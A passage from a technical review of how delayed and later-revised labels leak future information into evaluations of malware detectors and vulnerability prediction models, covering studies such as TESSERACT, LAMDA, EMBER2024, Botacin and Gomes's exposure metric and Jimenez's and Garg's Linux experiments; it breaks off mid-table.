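The first Piggybacking labels also used a cut-off of one, so the first two columns for this dataset differ mainly in the age of the labels. Newer labels raised accuracy on the malicious copies by 27 points and lowered it on the original apps by five. The last two columns use equally recent scans and differ only in the labelling rule, which changed accuracy on the original apps by 19 points.

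The 27 points are not comparable with the 19 points in the VirusTotal experiment. Relabelling changed both the reference apps and the answers that counted as correct, and the 267 copies are only 19% of the copies in the collection. The comparison also doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed, and the pattern in Piggybacking is what one would expect if the detector had become more likely to flag any app.

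A later experiment by Salem isolates the effect of the training labels. Every two weeks from July to November 2019, he rescanned the same 6,172 apps, relabelled them and retrained Drebin, a well-known Android detector. He tested each version on two sets of 100 apps that he had labelled by hand, so the correct answers stayed fixed. The MCC still fluctuated from one scan date to the next. For example, a cut-off of four generally produced better training labels, but from mid-September to mid-October a cut-off of one produced the best detector for one of the test sets. Over a few months, erratic changes in the products' verdicts can therefore hide any benefit from more mature labels.

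Salem proposes rescanning a hand-labelled set of apps, trying every cut-off from 1 to 60 and using the one that currently gives the best labels. In *Maat*, Salem and colleagues go further by training an algorithm on the reports for known apps to identify which products to trust. Its labels stayed accurate more consistently than those from fixed cut-offs, and no set of products was best for every collection and date. Both methods can also introduce look-ahead leakage. A rule tuned on November's reports puts information from November into the labels for a model dated July, even if the researcher applies the rule to July's scans.

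### Newer measurements and newer datasets

In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) followed 1,500 malware samples daily for 90 days from 21 November 2023. The average share of products that flagged a sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed flat. Each scan returned about 76 results, so roughly four more products flagged the average sample after 30 days.

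The rise probably understates what happens to new malware. The samples came from MalwareBazaar, where security specialists share files they already regard as malicious, and each had been submitted four to eleven days before the first measurement. The experiment therefore missed most of the first week, which accounted for about half of the gap in Miller and colleagues' delayed-release test.

The average number of detections can stay flat after 30 days while individual verdicts keep changing, as Zhu and colleagues recorded over a year, because gains and losses can balance. Both results suggest that waiting a month captures most of the improvement in the average count but does not settle every product's verdict. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) also plots detections by age, for PDF and Word files, but it checks each file only once, so it compares different files at different ages. Nobody appears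 to have repeated Zhu and colleagues' test of cut-offs on recent files. Their advice against a cut-off of one probably still holds, since a single glitch can change such a label. The exact upper end of the stable range is less certain because it depends on which products VirusTotal runs.

Recent datasets allow more time for antivirus verdicts to settle before files are labelled. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues collected a report on each file within 24 hours of its first submission and another at least 90 days later. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties flagged it, which stops an engine licensed to several products from counting more than once. They left out files that were neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless, so a glitch in one product cannot move a file straight from one class to the other. But they also used the later reports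 to choose which files to leave out, and someone running a detector would have had to judge those files when they arrived.

The dates still allow look-ahead leakage. The training files run from 24 September 2023 to 21 September 2024, and the test files start the next day. Joyce and colleagues collected the second report at least 90 days after submission, so the final labels for roughly the last quarter of the training period date from after the test period had begun. For harmless training files from 23 August 2024 onwards, even the required rescan after 30 days did not happen until the test period had begun.

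Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that went from zero detections to five or more in 2023 and 2024. They kept these files out of the training and test sets and released them as a separate, harder test. The main training set therefore lacks the clearest examples of malware that would first have been labelled benign, but it may include files that had one to four detections on their first day. Each public record gives the date of the latest scan and a single detection ratio, which is not enough to reconstruct the first-day labels.

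Some newer Android studies keep more of the verdict history. *LAMDA* records how verdicts changed between scans, and *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) collects VirusTotal's existing reports before requesting a new analysis. With both reports and their dates, a researcher can count the labels that changed and train on either set of labels.

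## Android malware tests that assume instant labels

Much of the work on time-aware malware testing comes from Android research. The best-known rules come from *TESSERACT*, which first appeared at a conference in 2019 and now has an extended version covering five years of apps. The rules put the apps in chronological order but leave the labels undated, and several later studies do the same.

### Three rules and one date

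The extended version uses 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps, dated January 2014 to December 2018. An app counts as malicious if at least four VirusTotal products flag it and as harmless if none does. Apps with one to three detections are left out. In the main experiment, the detectors train on the apps of 2014 and then run unchanged on those of 2015 to 2018. A fair test has to follow three rules:

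1. Every training app must be older than every test app. This is the same as temporal sample consistency.
2. In each test period, the harmless and the malicious apps must come from the same time window. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in the wild, which *TESSERACT* puts at about 10% for Android.

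The third rule matters because the share of malware changes what fraction of alarms are correct. Suppose a detector flags 70% of malicious apps and 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 apps of which 1,000 are malicious, it raises 700 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 61% of its alarms are correct. If 9,000 of the apps were malicious, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The Android detector Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 under all three rules. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. When the training and test data were both 90% malware, Drebin scored 0.80 in a chronological test instead of 0.47. Breaking a rule can also lower the score. Drebin scored only 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different time windows.

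Chronological order cost these detectors far more than the one point it cost Miller and colleagues' weekly retrained model, probably because they ran unchanged for four years. *TESSERACT* summarises such a run by the area under the curve of monthly scores:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (P_k + P_{k+1})/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here P_k is the score in month k and N is the number of months, so the AUT is close to a plain average. Drebin's AUT for the F1 score was 0.50 without updates. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers retrained the detector every month on all the apps seen so far, close to the 0.85 from cross-validation.

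The accompanying Python library takes a table of features, a list of labels and a list of dates, with one date per app, and splits the data by those dates. Suppose an app appeared on 10 December 2014, no product flagged it until February 2015, and six products flag it today. The dataset dates the app to December 2014 and labels it malicious. All three rules allow a model dated 31 December 2014 to train on it, even though the app's as-of label on that day was "harmless". The library can't detect this because its inputs don't include the date each label became known.

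*TESSERACT* discusses changing verdicts but treats its labels as reliable because Miller and colleagues had found that VirusTotal verdicts settle after about a year. That finding justifies only the test labels. *TESSERACT* also compared the dates of 25,000 apps with VirusTotal's first-seen dates, and they matched. This check confirmed when the apps appeared but did not cover when antivirus products issued their verdicts.

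Nobody has measured how much the undated labels add to these scores. In the main experiment, the effect is probably largest in the first test months. The training labels most likely to have changed belong to apps from late 2014, and variants of those apps would mostly appear soon afterwards. The leak would raise the start of the curve more than the end, making the detector seem to decay faster than it does. Monthly retraining is more exposed to the leak because every update adds a month of new apps with their final labels, so some of the rise from 0.50 to 0.79 may depend on verdicts that did not exist yet.

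To fix this, the library would need each app's earlier labels as well as the dates on which they changed, because early verdicts can be wrong, not just missing.

### Label dates in newer benchmarks

*LAMDA* contains 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo dated 2013 to 2025, except 2015. It uses the same labelling rule as *TESSERACT*. Each released row lists the file's hash, label, malware family, number of detections and the month of the app, but not the date of the label. Of the 369,906 malicious apps, 44,979 (12%) have exactly four detections, the minimum for a malicious label. If one product withdrew its verdict, such an app would move into the group that the dataset discards.

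The training set in the main experiment contains apps from January to November of 2013 and 2014. The first test uses apps from December of both years, the second uses apps from 2016 and 2017, and the third uses apps from 2018 to 2025. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 score of 97% in the first test, 59% in the second and 47% in the third.

The missing year happens to reduce the leakage. More than a year separates the last training app from the first 2016 test app, so a model dated to the end of 2015 could have used labels that had mostly settled. The December tests have no such gap, and the apps from December 2013 are older than half of the training data. Some of the fall from 97% to 59% may therefore come from an inflated first score, although a drop that large is hard to explain without real drift.

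The features have a similar problem. *LAMDA* builds one feature list from the training portions of all years, so the features chosen for a model trained on 2014 apps depend partly on apps from the 2020s. The effect on the score is probably small, because a feature that never occurs in the old apps can't help a model trained on them.

A recent plan for testing Windows detectors controls leakage much more thoroughly but also leaves the labels undated. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) describes a system that ranks suspicious files for investigators, but has no results yet. The experiment will use the EMBER2024 files in order of their first submission, remove exact duplicates across the training and test sets, and fix every threshold before testing. It will use the labels released with the dataset.

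Alharbi and Syed will set the alarm threshold on the last weeks of the training period. As the previous section explained, the final labels for those weeks date from after the test began. The threshold will therefore depend on the part of the training data that contains the most information from the future.

The plan also compares ways of detecting drift. Some use only the files and the model's scores, while the method they are compared with tracks the model's accuracy, which requires labels. The test lasts 12 weeks, or 84 days, but EMBER2024's final labels come from scans at least 90 days after submission, so even the first test file got its final label after the test ended. If the accuracy-based method receives these labels immediately, it will raise its alarm much earlier than it could have in practice, and the methods that need no labels will look worse.

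Arp and colleagues list "temporal snooping", which means ignoring the time order of the data, among ten common pitfalls. It is one form of a wider fault, training on data that would not be available in practice. Training on labels from the future also fits that description, but the usual check for temporal snooping does not detect it. Alharbi and Syed plan to measure the effect of temporal snooping by running the same system on a random split and a chronological split. Both runs will use the final labels, so the difference between them will not include the leakage from those labels.

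### Retraining with an oracle

A detector that learns from new apps needs labels for them. In a simulation, these usually come from an oracle, a source that returns the correct label on request. The simplest oracle is the dataset itself, which already contains every label.

Much of this research aims to reduce the number of labels needed. Active learning methods do this by choosing which files an analyst should label. In *TESSERACT*, Drebin's AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.63 when the researchers labelled the 1% of apps it classified with the least confidence each month. This took 1,993 labels over four years, compared with 201,490 for labelling every app, and achieved almost half of the improvement that full labelling did. The comparison leaves out the time an analyst needs to produce the labels.

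A current example is Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. They tested eight ways of choosing files on Windows programs, which arrived in monthly batches, and on Android apps, which arrived every quarter. Each round has five steps:

1. The current detector classifies the new batch, which gives its score for that period.
2. A selection method picks between 1% and 10% of the files, and the oracle labels them.
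3. The detector retrains with these labels.
4. In some runs the retrained detector then labels the remaining files about which it is most confident, and these provisional labels also join the training set.
5. The updated detector moves on to the next batch.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) detected 57% of the Windows malware if it was never retrained and 87% if it was retrained with all labels. With 10% of the labels, the method with the best overall results reached 85%. The corresponding figures for a simpler model on the Android apps were 75%, 82% and 84%.

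All the requested labels must be correct and arrive between two batches. A program submitted on 31 March must have its label before the first program of April. Minnei and colleagues include no waiting time in their method or experiments. For Windows, 1.5 million files over two years come to about 62,500 a month, so a 10% budget means 6,250 labels a month. At an hour per file, the estimate that experts gave Miller and colleagues, this would take 39 full-time analysts. The Android test is more plausible in practice, since its 10% budget is about 1,400 apps a quarter, enough work for three analysts.

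The main conclusion, that a tenth of the labels is nearly as good as all of them, may well hold when labels are delayed, because the detector with full labelling also gets its labels instantly and an analyst would finish a small batch of requests sooner than a large one. The absolute detection rates are less reliable, since both detectors' scores are probably too high.

Minnei and colleagues give the Android training period as 2017 to 2021 and the test period as January 2020 to June 2022. If these dates are correct, some training apps are newer than some test apps. The dates may be a misprint, because the rest of the design keeps the batches in chronological order.

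### Counting how long malware stays missed

Botacin and Gomes drop the assumption that the oracle answers at once. Their experiment also uses a different score. The detection rate counts a missed file once, whether the detector learns to recognise it the next day or never. Their exposure metric counts the file again in every period in which it remains undetected:

exposure = Σ over periods d, Σ over malicious files s, of FN(s, d)

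FN(s, d) is 1 if file s has already appeared and the detector of period d misses it, and 0 otherwise. Relative exposure divides this sum by its largest possible value, the exposure of a user with no detector.

In this example, a detector faces three malicious files over five periods. File A belongs to a new family that the detector can recognise only after retraining. The detector catches file B at once and never catches file C. It retrains in time for period 3 if labels are instant, but only in time for period 5 if they arrive two periods late.

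| File | Appears in period | Periods missed, instant labels | Periods missed, late labels | Periods missed, no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure | | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Relative exposure | | 42% | 58% | 100% |

In both cases the detector catches one in three files when the files first appear, so the usual detection rate is the same. But the late labels raise exposure by 40% because users remain unprotected against A for two more periods.

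Early mistakes weigh heavily in this metric. Over 250 periods, a file missed from the start can add 250 points, while a file that appears in the last period adds at most one. Botacin and Gomes describe the growth as exponential, but it is closer to quadratic. If r malicious files arrive in each period and the detector never catches any, exposure after n periods is r × n(n + 1)/2. Under this metric, every file also stays dangerous forever, even though attackers abandon campaigns and their servers go offline. Botacin and Gomes suggest leaving out files that have stopped working, but researchers would need outside information to identify them.

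### Delaying the labels

The periods are the roughly 250 batches of 500 DREBIN apps described earlier, with apps ordered by the date they first appeared on VirusTotal. The detector is a random forest trained on text features. Malware is scarce in DREBIN, so Botacin and Gomes randomly discarded harmless training apps until there were six for each malicious one. They averaged ten runs to even out this randomness and rejected any setting with a false positive rate above 1%.

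Two common drift detectors trigger the forest's retraining. DDM detects a rise in the model's error rate, and EDDM detects errors that come closer together. Neither can measure errors until the correct labels arrive. Retraining takes no time in the simulation, which separates the effect of label delay from that of training time.

With instant labels, retraining after each alarm roughly halved exposure compared with a forest that was never retrained. The researchers then delayed every label by a fixed number of periods.

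| Label delay in periods | Relative exposure | Increase over no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0% |
| 10 | 55% | 12% |
| 30 | 65% | 33% |
| 50 | 72% | 47% |
| 70 | 79% | 61% |
| 90 | 90% | 84% |

Botacin and Gomes summarise the effect as about 50% more exposure on average, which fits the 46% average increase in their detailed results for nine delays from 10 to 90 periods. Elsewhere they report a 50% increase at a delay of 81 periods for DDM and 61 for EDDM. These figures don't quite match their detailed results, which give a 78% increase at a delay of 80. They also report that retraining no longer helped beyond these points.

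We can learn little about an antivirus company from an average over such long delays. Botacin and Gomes repeated the experiment on AndroZoo apps collected in 2016 and 2017, which filled about 270 periods averaging 2.7 days each. At that length, 81 periods are about seven months. They also cite an earlier measurement in which half of the antivirus products took around 19 days to respond, or about seven periods. If DREBIN's periods are of similar length, a realistic delay is near the top of the table, where exposure rises by about 12%.

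Even this figure depends on how the researcher divides the data into periods. When the oracle was 20,000 apps behind, exposure rose by 41% with periods of 500 apps (a delay of 40 periods), but by only about 6% with periods of 100 apps (a delay of 200 periods). Delay clearly raises exposure, but these percentages should not be applied to another detector.

### Waiting in a queue

In a second experiment, labels are delayed because the oracle has limited capacity, such as a sandbox that can run only so many apps in each period. Apps it cannot handle wait for the next period. The table gives exposure as a share of what it would be with instant labels. The last column adds a second classifier, described in the next part of this section.

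| Apps the oracle can label per period | Correct labels only | With provisional labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172% | 143% |
| 50 | 139% | 137% |
| 200 | 114% | 122% |
| 300 | 104% | 124% |
| 500 | 100% | 111% |

These queues never clear. If 500 apps arrive each period and the oracle labels c apps per period in order of arrival, an app from period n gets its label around period 500n/c. With a capacity of 50, the oracle has labeled apps only up to period 25 when the experiment ends. With a capacity of 10, it has labeled apps only up to period 5, and 98% of the apps never get a label.

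The "up to 75%" in the abstract of Botacin and Gomes comes from the experiment's worst setting, where exposure was 175% of its level with instant labels and the forest hardly ever retrained. The figure is best read as the added exposure from losing nearly all the benefit of retraining. An oracle that could label 300 of the 500 apps kept exposure within 4% of the ideal even though its backlog grew throughout, possibly because most of DREBIN's drift came early, when the backlog was still small.

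Sending the oracle only the apps the forest is unsure about shortens the queue. When only apps with less than 80% confidence were sent, the oracle received 48 per period on average, so with a capacity of 50 it could label most of them without delay. Yet exposure was 150%, compared with 139% when every app joined the queue and most were never labeled. The filter helped only when the capacity was 10, where it lowered exposure from 172% to 153%.

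The filter probably fails because it hides the forest's confident mistakes. If the forest classifies a new kind of malware as harmless with high confidence, the filter never sends the app to the oracle, and the drift detector never receives the error. Immediate labels for only the uncertain apps can therefore be less useful than delayed labels for a broader set. Miller and colleagues also got better results with another selection rule than with choosing the files that had the least certain predictions.

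### Provisional labels from a second classifier

While an app waits for its correct label, a second classifier can give it a provisional one. For this, Botacin and Gomes used a copy of the main forest, trained on all the harmless apps instead of a reduced sample. The drift detector uses the provisional label until the oracle supplies the correct one. The second classifier has to be retrained along with the first, or its labels become less accurate as apps change.

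Botacin and Gomes describe the benefit in two incompatible ways. Provisional labels reduce the loss to 30% of its original value according to the abstract, but reduce exposure by about 30% according to the list of findings. The results in the table above support a more modest claim. At the smallest capacity, exposure fell from 172% to 143%, a drop of 29 percentage points, or 17%, which leaves 60% of the extra exposure.

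Botacin and Gomes tested 15 combinations of confidence filter and capacity with room for at least 200 apps per period. Adding provisional labels worsened exposure in 13 of them, improved it in one and made no difference in one. The second classifier's mistakes can trigger needless retraining or end up in the training data. Provisional labels did better with fixed delays, where they cancelled the effect of an 11-period delay, made no difference at around 45 periods and helped again at longer delays.

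Minnei and colleagues found a similar pattern with different data and methods. Detectors retrained only on their own confident predictions generally did worse than detectors that were never retrained. These predictions helped when the oracle had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct labels grew. Provisional labels therefore seem most useful to a team that checks a few files but cannot check many.

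Botacin and Gomes release the final label only after a delay, as when a bank learns later which payments were fraudulent. Their DREBIN results therefore measure the effect of slow correction, not of wrong early verdicts. The exception is the runs with provisional labels, where the system can act on early labels that may be wrong. Adding these labels raised exposure by 11% when every period had room for all 500 apps. But they came from a copy of the forest, which makes different mistakes from dozens of antivirus products, so the 11% is weak evidence of how wrong antivirus verdicts would affect exposure.

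## Predicting vulnerable files from the flaws known at the time

In vulnerability prediction, a model ranks a project's source files by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit). Reviewers can then start with the riskiest files, which matters in a project like the Linux kernel, which has more than 16,000 files. Label delay is a serious problem here because new source code, unlike a new program file, gets no early verdict, and years often pass before somebody reports a flaw in it.

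### How a file gets its label

Researchers often take their labels from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly reported flaws. A record lists the software versions that the flaw affects and identifies the code change that fixed it. Researchers label the files modified by that change as vulnerable in every affected release, and all other files as harmless.

Suppose a file contains a flaw from release 1 onwards, and somebody reports the flaw shortly after release 4. A dataset built today labels the file vulnerable in all four releases. But a team training a model when release 3 came out would have labelled the file harmless, so it was a believed negative at that time.

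*The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) criticises what it calls the perfect-labelling assumption. Researchers make this assumption when they train on today's labels, as if people had known about every flaw from the day it entered the code. In the notation above, the model dated T trains on y_i(M) instead of y_i(T).

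Even today's labels are incomplete. *Learning from What We Know* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2020) reports 598 vulnerable files in Linux 3.0 but only 113 in Linux 4.14, which came out six years later. People had had less time to find flaws in the newer version, which is a likelier reason for the difference than safer code. Some labels are also wrong for reasons unrelated to timing, so waiting longer would not correct them. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports that roughly 20% to 71% of "vulnerable" labels in real-world datasets are inaccurate.

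### Three projects and two sets of training labels

Jimenez and colleagues tested prediction models on the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark. An earlier version of the experiment, in Jimenez's doctoral thesis *Evaluating Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2018), covers 1,593 vulnerabilities and 1,898 vulnerable files. Between 1% and 7% of the files in a release were vulnerable. The test releases were 61 versions of Linux, six of OpenSSL and seven of Wireshark, and each model was trained on the three releases before the one it was tested on.

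The thesis compares four kinds of features:

- code metrics, such as a file's length and complexity, how often it has changed and how many developers have worked on it
- imports, the other files that it includes
- function calls, the functions that it uses
- text mining, which counts how often each word or symbol occurs in the file.

Jimenez tried five learning algorithms and chose random forests, which did best with all four. Because vulnerable files are rare, Jimenez also trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by combining the features of real ones.

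Each model was trained twice, once on all the flaws in the dataset and once on only those reported by the release date. The test labels included all known flaws in both cases. Only the training labels differed, so the comparison matches the definition of inflation given earlier.

With all labels, the thesis reports an MCC of 0.80 for Linux, 0.65 for OpenSSL and 0.40 for Wireshark. With only the labels known at the time, the 2019 paper reports a mean MCC of 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark. The two sets of figures come from different versions of the experiment, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the Linux score of 0.08 is close to guessing, which nobody would have expected from a model that had scored 0.80. These results led Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023) to run a similar test on other software in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability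 Prediction Models*.

Garg and colleagues, who include Jimenez, found a similar fall within a single experiment. They trained on one release and tested on the next, using 36 releases of Linux and ten each of OpenSSL and Wireshark. The table gives averages over all three projects. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. LSTM-RF is a newer method in which a neural network processes the code as a sequence and passes the features it extracts to a random forest.

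| Model | MCC, all labels | MCC, labels known at the time | Detection rate, all → known | Precision, all → known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | 0.49 | 0.06 | 32% → 2% | 85% → 31% |
| Imports | 0.46 | 0.06 | 30% → 2% | 83% → 34% |
| Function calls | 0.52 | 0.07 | 36% → 3% | 84% → 34% |
| Text mining | 0.52 | 0.06 | 36% → 2% | 83% → 29% |
| LSTM-RF | 0.47 | 0.29 | 32% → 21% | 80% → 47% |

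Garg and colleagues also tried flagging every file that had changed since the previous release. This rule had an MCC of 0.06 for Linux, 0.09 for Wireshark and 0.10 for OpenSSL, so the four older models did no better than a rule that needs no training.

The older models lost most of their detection rate because they flagged far fewer files. A model that has seen few vulnerable examples rarely gives any file a probability above the usual threshold. Its MCC can then fall sharply even if it still ranks the files sensibly, and reviewers who start at the top of the list would not notice. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that flags only its most suspicious files should normally have higher precision. Here precision fell by more than half, so the ranking probably got worse too.

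When Jimenez trained the text-mining model on all labels, nearly all of the ten files it ranked highest were vulnerable, for both Linux and OpenSSL. The same count for models trained on the labels known at the time would be more useful to a review team than the MCC, but the thesis doesn't report it.

### Files that carry over to the next release

Most of a project's code stays the same from one release to the next. Garg and colleagues found that only 30% of Linux files changed between releases on average, though the figure was over 70% for Wireshark and OpenSSL. An unchanged file with an undiscovered flaw can therefore appear in both the training release and the test release. If the researcher trains on all labels, including those for flaws discovered later, the model learns that the file is vulnerable and is then tested on the same file.

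To see how much models relied on such files, Garg and colleagues split the vulnerable test files into those already vulnerable in the training release and those that were new. Every model in this comparison trained on all labels.

| Model | Project | Detected, already in training | Detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | Linux | 48% | 9% |
| Code metrics | Wireshark | 55% | 15% |
| Code metrics | OpenSSL | 54% | 18% |
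| Text mining | Linux | 57% | 45% |
| Text mining | Wireshark | 57% | 16% |
| Text mining | OpenSSL | 65% | 18% |

Five of the six comparisons show a large gap, but in Wireshark the function-call model detected slightly more of the new files than of the old ones. Still, much of the high score with all labels seems to come from recognising files whose answers were in the training data.

Another test in Jimenez's thesis supports the same conclusion. It compared the probability of vulnerability that a model gave a file just before and just after developers fixed its flaw. The probability should have fallen after the fix but did not do so reliably. Jimenez concludes that the models pick up features associated with vulnerabilities, such as calls to dangerous functions, and that a fix seldom changes those features much. Reviewers can use such a model to find where flaws tend to occur, but not to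 confirm that a particular flaw is present. Its test results could also improve a lot if its training data revealed which files would later turn out to be vulnerable.

This look-ahead leakage is more direct than in the malware example with file A, because the late label can itself be one that the model must predict in the test, as with the repeated files in the VirusTotal experiment.

### Two PHP applications at three levels of realism

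Sellitto and colleagues separated the effect of ordering the releases from the effect of dating the labels. They used 95 releases of phpMyAdmin, a database administration tool, with 75 vulnerabilities, and 71 releases of the learning platform Moodle, with 51. Their model was a random forest with twelve code metrics. They tested it in three ways:

| Test | Training files | Training labels | Test labels |
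|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | from any release | all flaws in the dataset | all flaws in the dataset |
| Ordered releases | from the three previous releases | all flaws in the dataset | all flaws in the dataset |
| Ordered releases with dated labels | from the three previous releases | flaws published before the test release | flaws published before the test release |

They ran each test on the original data, on data with harmless files randomly removed until the classes were equal (undersampling), and on data with artificial vulnerable files added using SMOTE.

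On the original data, cross-validation gave an MCC of 0.85 for phpMyAdmin and 0.79 for Moodle. Scores were slightly higher when the releases were put in time order. They fell, and varied much more from release to release, when the labels were also limited to the flaws known at the time. Sellitto and colleagues give the results for ordered releases only as box plots, so the exact size of this drop is not available. In the VirusTotal experiment, restricting the labels in this way also had a far larger effect than ordering the files.

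Keeping the releases in order probably lowers performance so little here because neighbouring releases are so alike. The model trains on the three releases just before the test release, and with all labels, this training data already contains the answers for many of the test files.

The results with classes balanced by SMOTE are harder to interpret. The MCC in cross-validation was 0.98 for phpMyAdmin and 0.99 for Moodle. Only 5.9% of phpMyAdmin's files and 0.7% of Moodle's are vulnerable, yet the model flagged more than half of the test files, and 99% of those were vulnerable. The test sets must therefore have contained artificial vulnerable files, so these scores are little evidence of how well the model would work on a real release.

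With undersampling, ordering the releases by date cut precision from 97% for phpMyAdmin and 91% for Moodle to between 20% and 40%, even before the labels were limited to flaws known at the time. Sellitto and colleagues suspect that the training sets had become too small, because three releases contain few vulnerable files and undersampling keeps only as many harmless ones. If they are right, having too few examples can sharply reduce precision even when every label is correct.

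Sellitto and colleagues limited both the training labels and the test labels to the flaws known at the time. Researchers disagree about whether test labels should be limited this way, a question that *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* takes up for vulnerability data. Limiting them makes inflation harder to measure, because the two models are scored against different labels and part of the loss in performance could come from that difference.

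### Wrong negatives or too few positives

Labels known at the time mark some vulnerable files as safe because their flaws have not been found yet, and training on them teaches the model that flawed code is safe. They also leave the model fewer vulnerable examples to learn from. Both effects would lower the score, but they call for different remedies.

Sellitto and colleagues favour the second explanation. People seldom report a flaw before the next release comes out, so a training set labelled only with the flaws known at the time contains very few vulnerable files. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because limiting the labels in this way always changed both factors at once.

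Jimenez's thesis comes closer to an answer by adding a third training set. This set includes the flaws reported by the release date, but Jimenez removed files whose flaws had not yet been reported instead of labelling them harmless. The model therefore trains on few vulnerable files, but none are mislabelled because of late reporting. Most of the fall in MCC, precision and detection rate already occurred with this set. Restoring the removed files and labelling them harmless lowered the scores further, but by less. Jimenez therefore attributes most of the loss to the shortage of vulnerable examples. These results, too, are available only as box plots.

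The class proportions make this plausible. If 7% of a release's files are vulnerable and nobody has reported any of them, only 7% of the "harmless" labels are wrong, but no positive examples remain. In the VirusTotal dataset, where most files were malware, the late labels left plenty of positives and mainly added mislabeled malware to the small harmless class. The two experiments may therefore have measured different effects of the same kind of leakage.

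More evidence comes from TROVON, a model that Garg and colleagues designed to avoid believed negatives. It works like a translation program:

1. It takes files in which developers have fixed a flaw and pairs each function they changed with its corrected version.
2. It learns to turn the flawed code into the corrected code and to leave the other functions in those files unchanged.
3. It then processes every file in the next release and flags a file if it changes any part of it.

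TROVON trains only on files with a reported flaw. The functions it treats as harmless could still contain a second flaw, but fewer than 0.25% of files had one flaw that developers had fixed and another they had not. Its MCC fell from 0.74 with all labels to 0.39 with only those known at the time. Functions wrongly treated as harmless can hardly explain that drop, so having fewer known flaws must account for most of it.

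TROVON's scores are not comparable with those of the other models. For Linux 3.0, Garg and colleagues report a precision of 84%, a detection rate of 89% and an MCC of 0.70. If about 3% of the test files had been vulnerable, as in a typical Linux release, the same precision and detection rate would give an MCC of 0.86. An MCC of 0.70 fits a test in which about half of the files are vulnerable, whereas the text-mining model's averages fit tests on whole releases. TROVON's advantage over the other models may therefore be smaller than it looks, and its fall from 0.74 to 0.39 is only rough evidence about the cause.

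Changes to the test data can also cause a large drop in performance without any late labels. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found that the average area under the precision-recall curve for Linux fell from 0.805 to 0.016, mainly because they added ordinary code changes until there were 217 safe changes for every dangerous one. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) likewise found that models with reported scores of up to 99% did much worse on entire codebases than on the code changes that fixed known flaws. Jimenez's comparison avoids this problem because it tests its models on the same files.

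### An experiment that would separate the causes

Jimenez's third training set leaves one ambiguity because it differs from the full set in two ways. It has fewer vulnerable files, and they are the ones whose flaws people found early. These flaws may be easier to spot than those found later, or sit in code that more people read. Adding a training set with a random selection of vulnerable files would settle the ambiguity. For example, a release might have 1,000 files, 40 of them vulnerable, with flaws reported in eight by the release date.

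| Training set | Labelled vulnerable | Vulnerable but labelled harmless | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Random eight | 8 chosen at random | 0 | 32 |
| Reported eight | 8 reported by the release date | 0 | 32 |
| Labels known at the time | 8 reported by the release date | 32 | 0 |

The difference between "all labels" and "random eight" comes from having fewer positives. The difference between "random eight" and "reported eight" comes from which flaws people find first, and the last step adds the effect of files wrongly labelled as negative. The researcher should repeat the random choice many times, because eight files can be an unusually good or bad sample. Jimenez's thesis has results for every training set except "random eight".

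Tests should report separate scores for files that carry over from the previous release and for new files. Removing 32 vulnerable files from the training set also removes labels that would help the classifier identify those same files in the next release. Without separate scores, the resulting drop in score would look like a general inability to learn from eight examples.

The order of the steps also matters. By the time the wrong negatives are added, the model may already be so poor that they can't do much more harm, so their measured effect will be small. To check this, the researcher could start from the full set, mislabel five, ten or twenty of the 40 vulnerable files, and compare each result with that of removing the same files. If mislabelling lowers performance much more than removal does while many positives remain, wrong negatives are more harmful than Jimenez's results suggest.

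If wrong negatives are the main problem, a development team could leave unreviewed files out of the training data, as TROVON does, or give them less weight. If the main problem is a shortage of positives, these changes will help little, and the team needs more confirmed flaws. Sellitto and colleagues suggest training on a project's whole history instead of its last three releases, which would add old flaws already found by the training date. Flaws from other projects are less promising, because Garg and colleagues report that models often fail to transfer between projects.

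## Whether the test labels should be dated too

Dating the training labels doesn't settle which labels a model's predictions should be scored against, and researchers in vulnerability prediction disagree about this. Jimenez and colleagues scored their models against all known flaws, whereas Sellitto and colleagues counted only those already public when the release came out. In *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, Paramitha, Feng and Massacci argue that test labels should be dated too.

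Mature test labels show whether the flagged code had a flaw, while dated test labels show how the alarm would have looked to the person who received it. Paramitha and colleagues give the example of log4j, a Java logging library. A flaw that became public in 2021 affects a version whose support ended in 2015. If a model had flagged that code in 2015, its users would have found no evidence for the alarm and counted it as a false positive for years.

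### An early warning in numbers

Suppose two models review the same 100 files at the start of 2020. Ten of the files are vulnerable, and people report four of the flaws during 2020 and the other six by 2026.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, flaw reported in 2020 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
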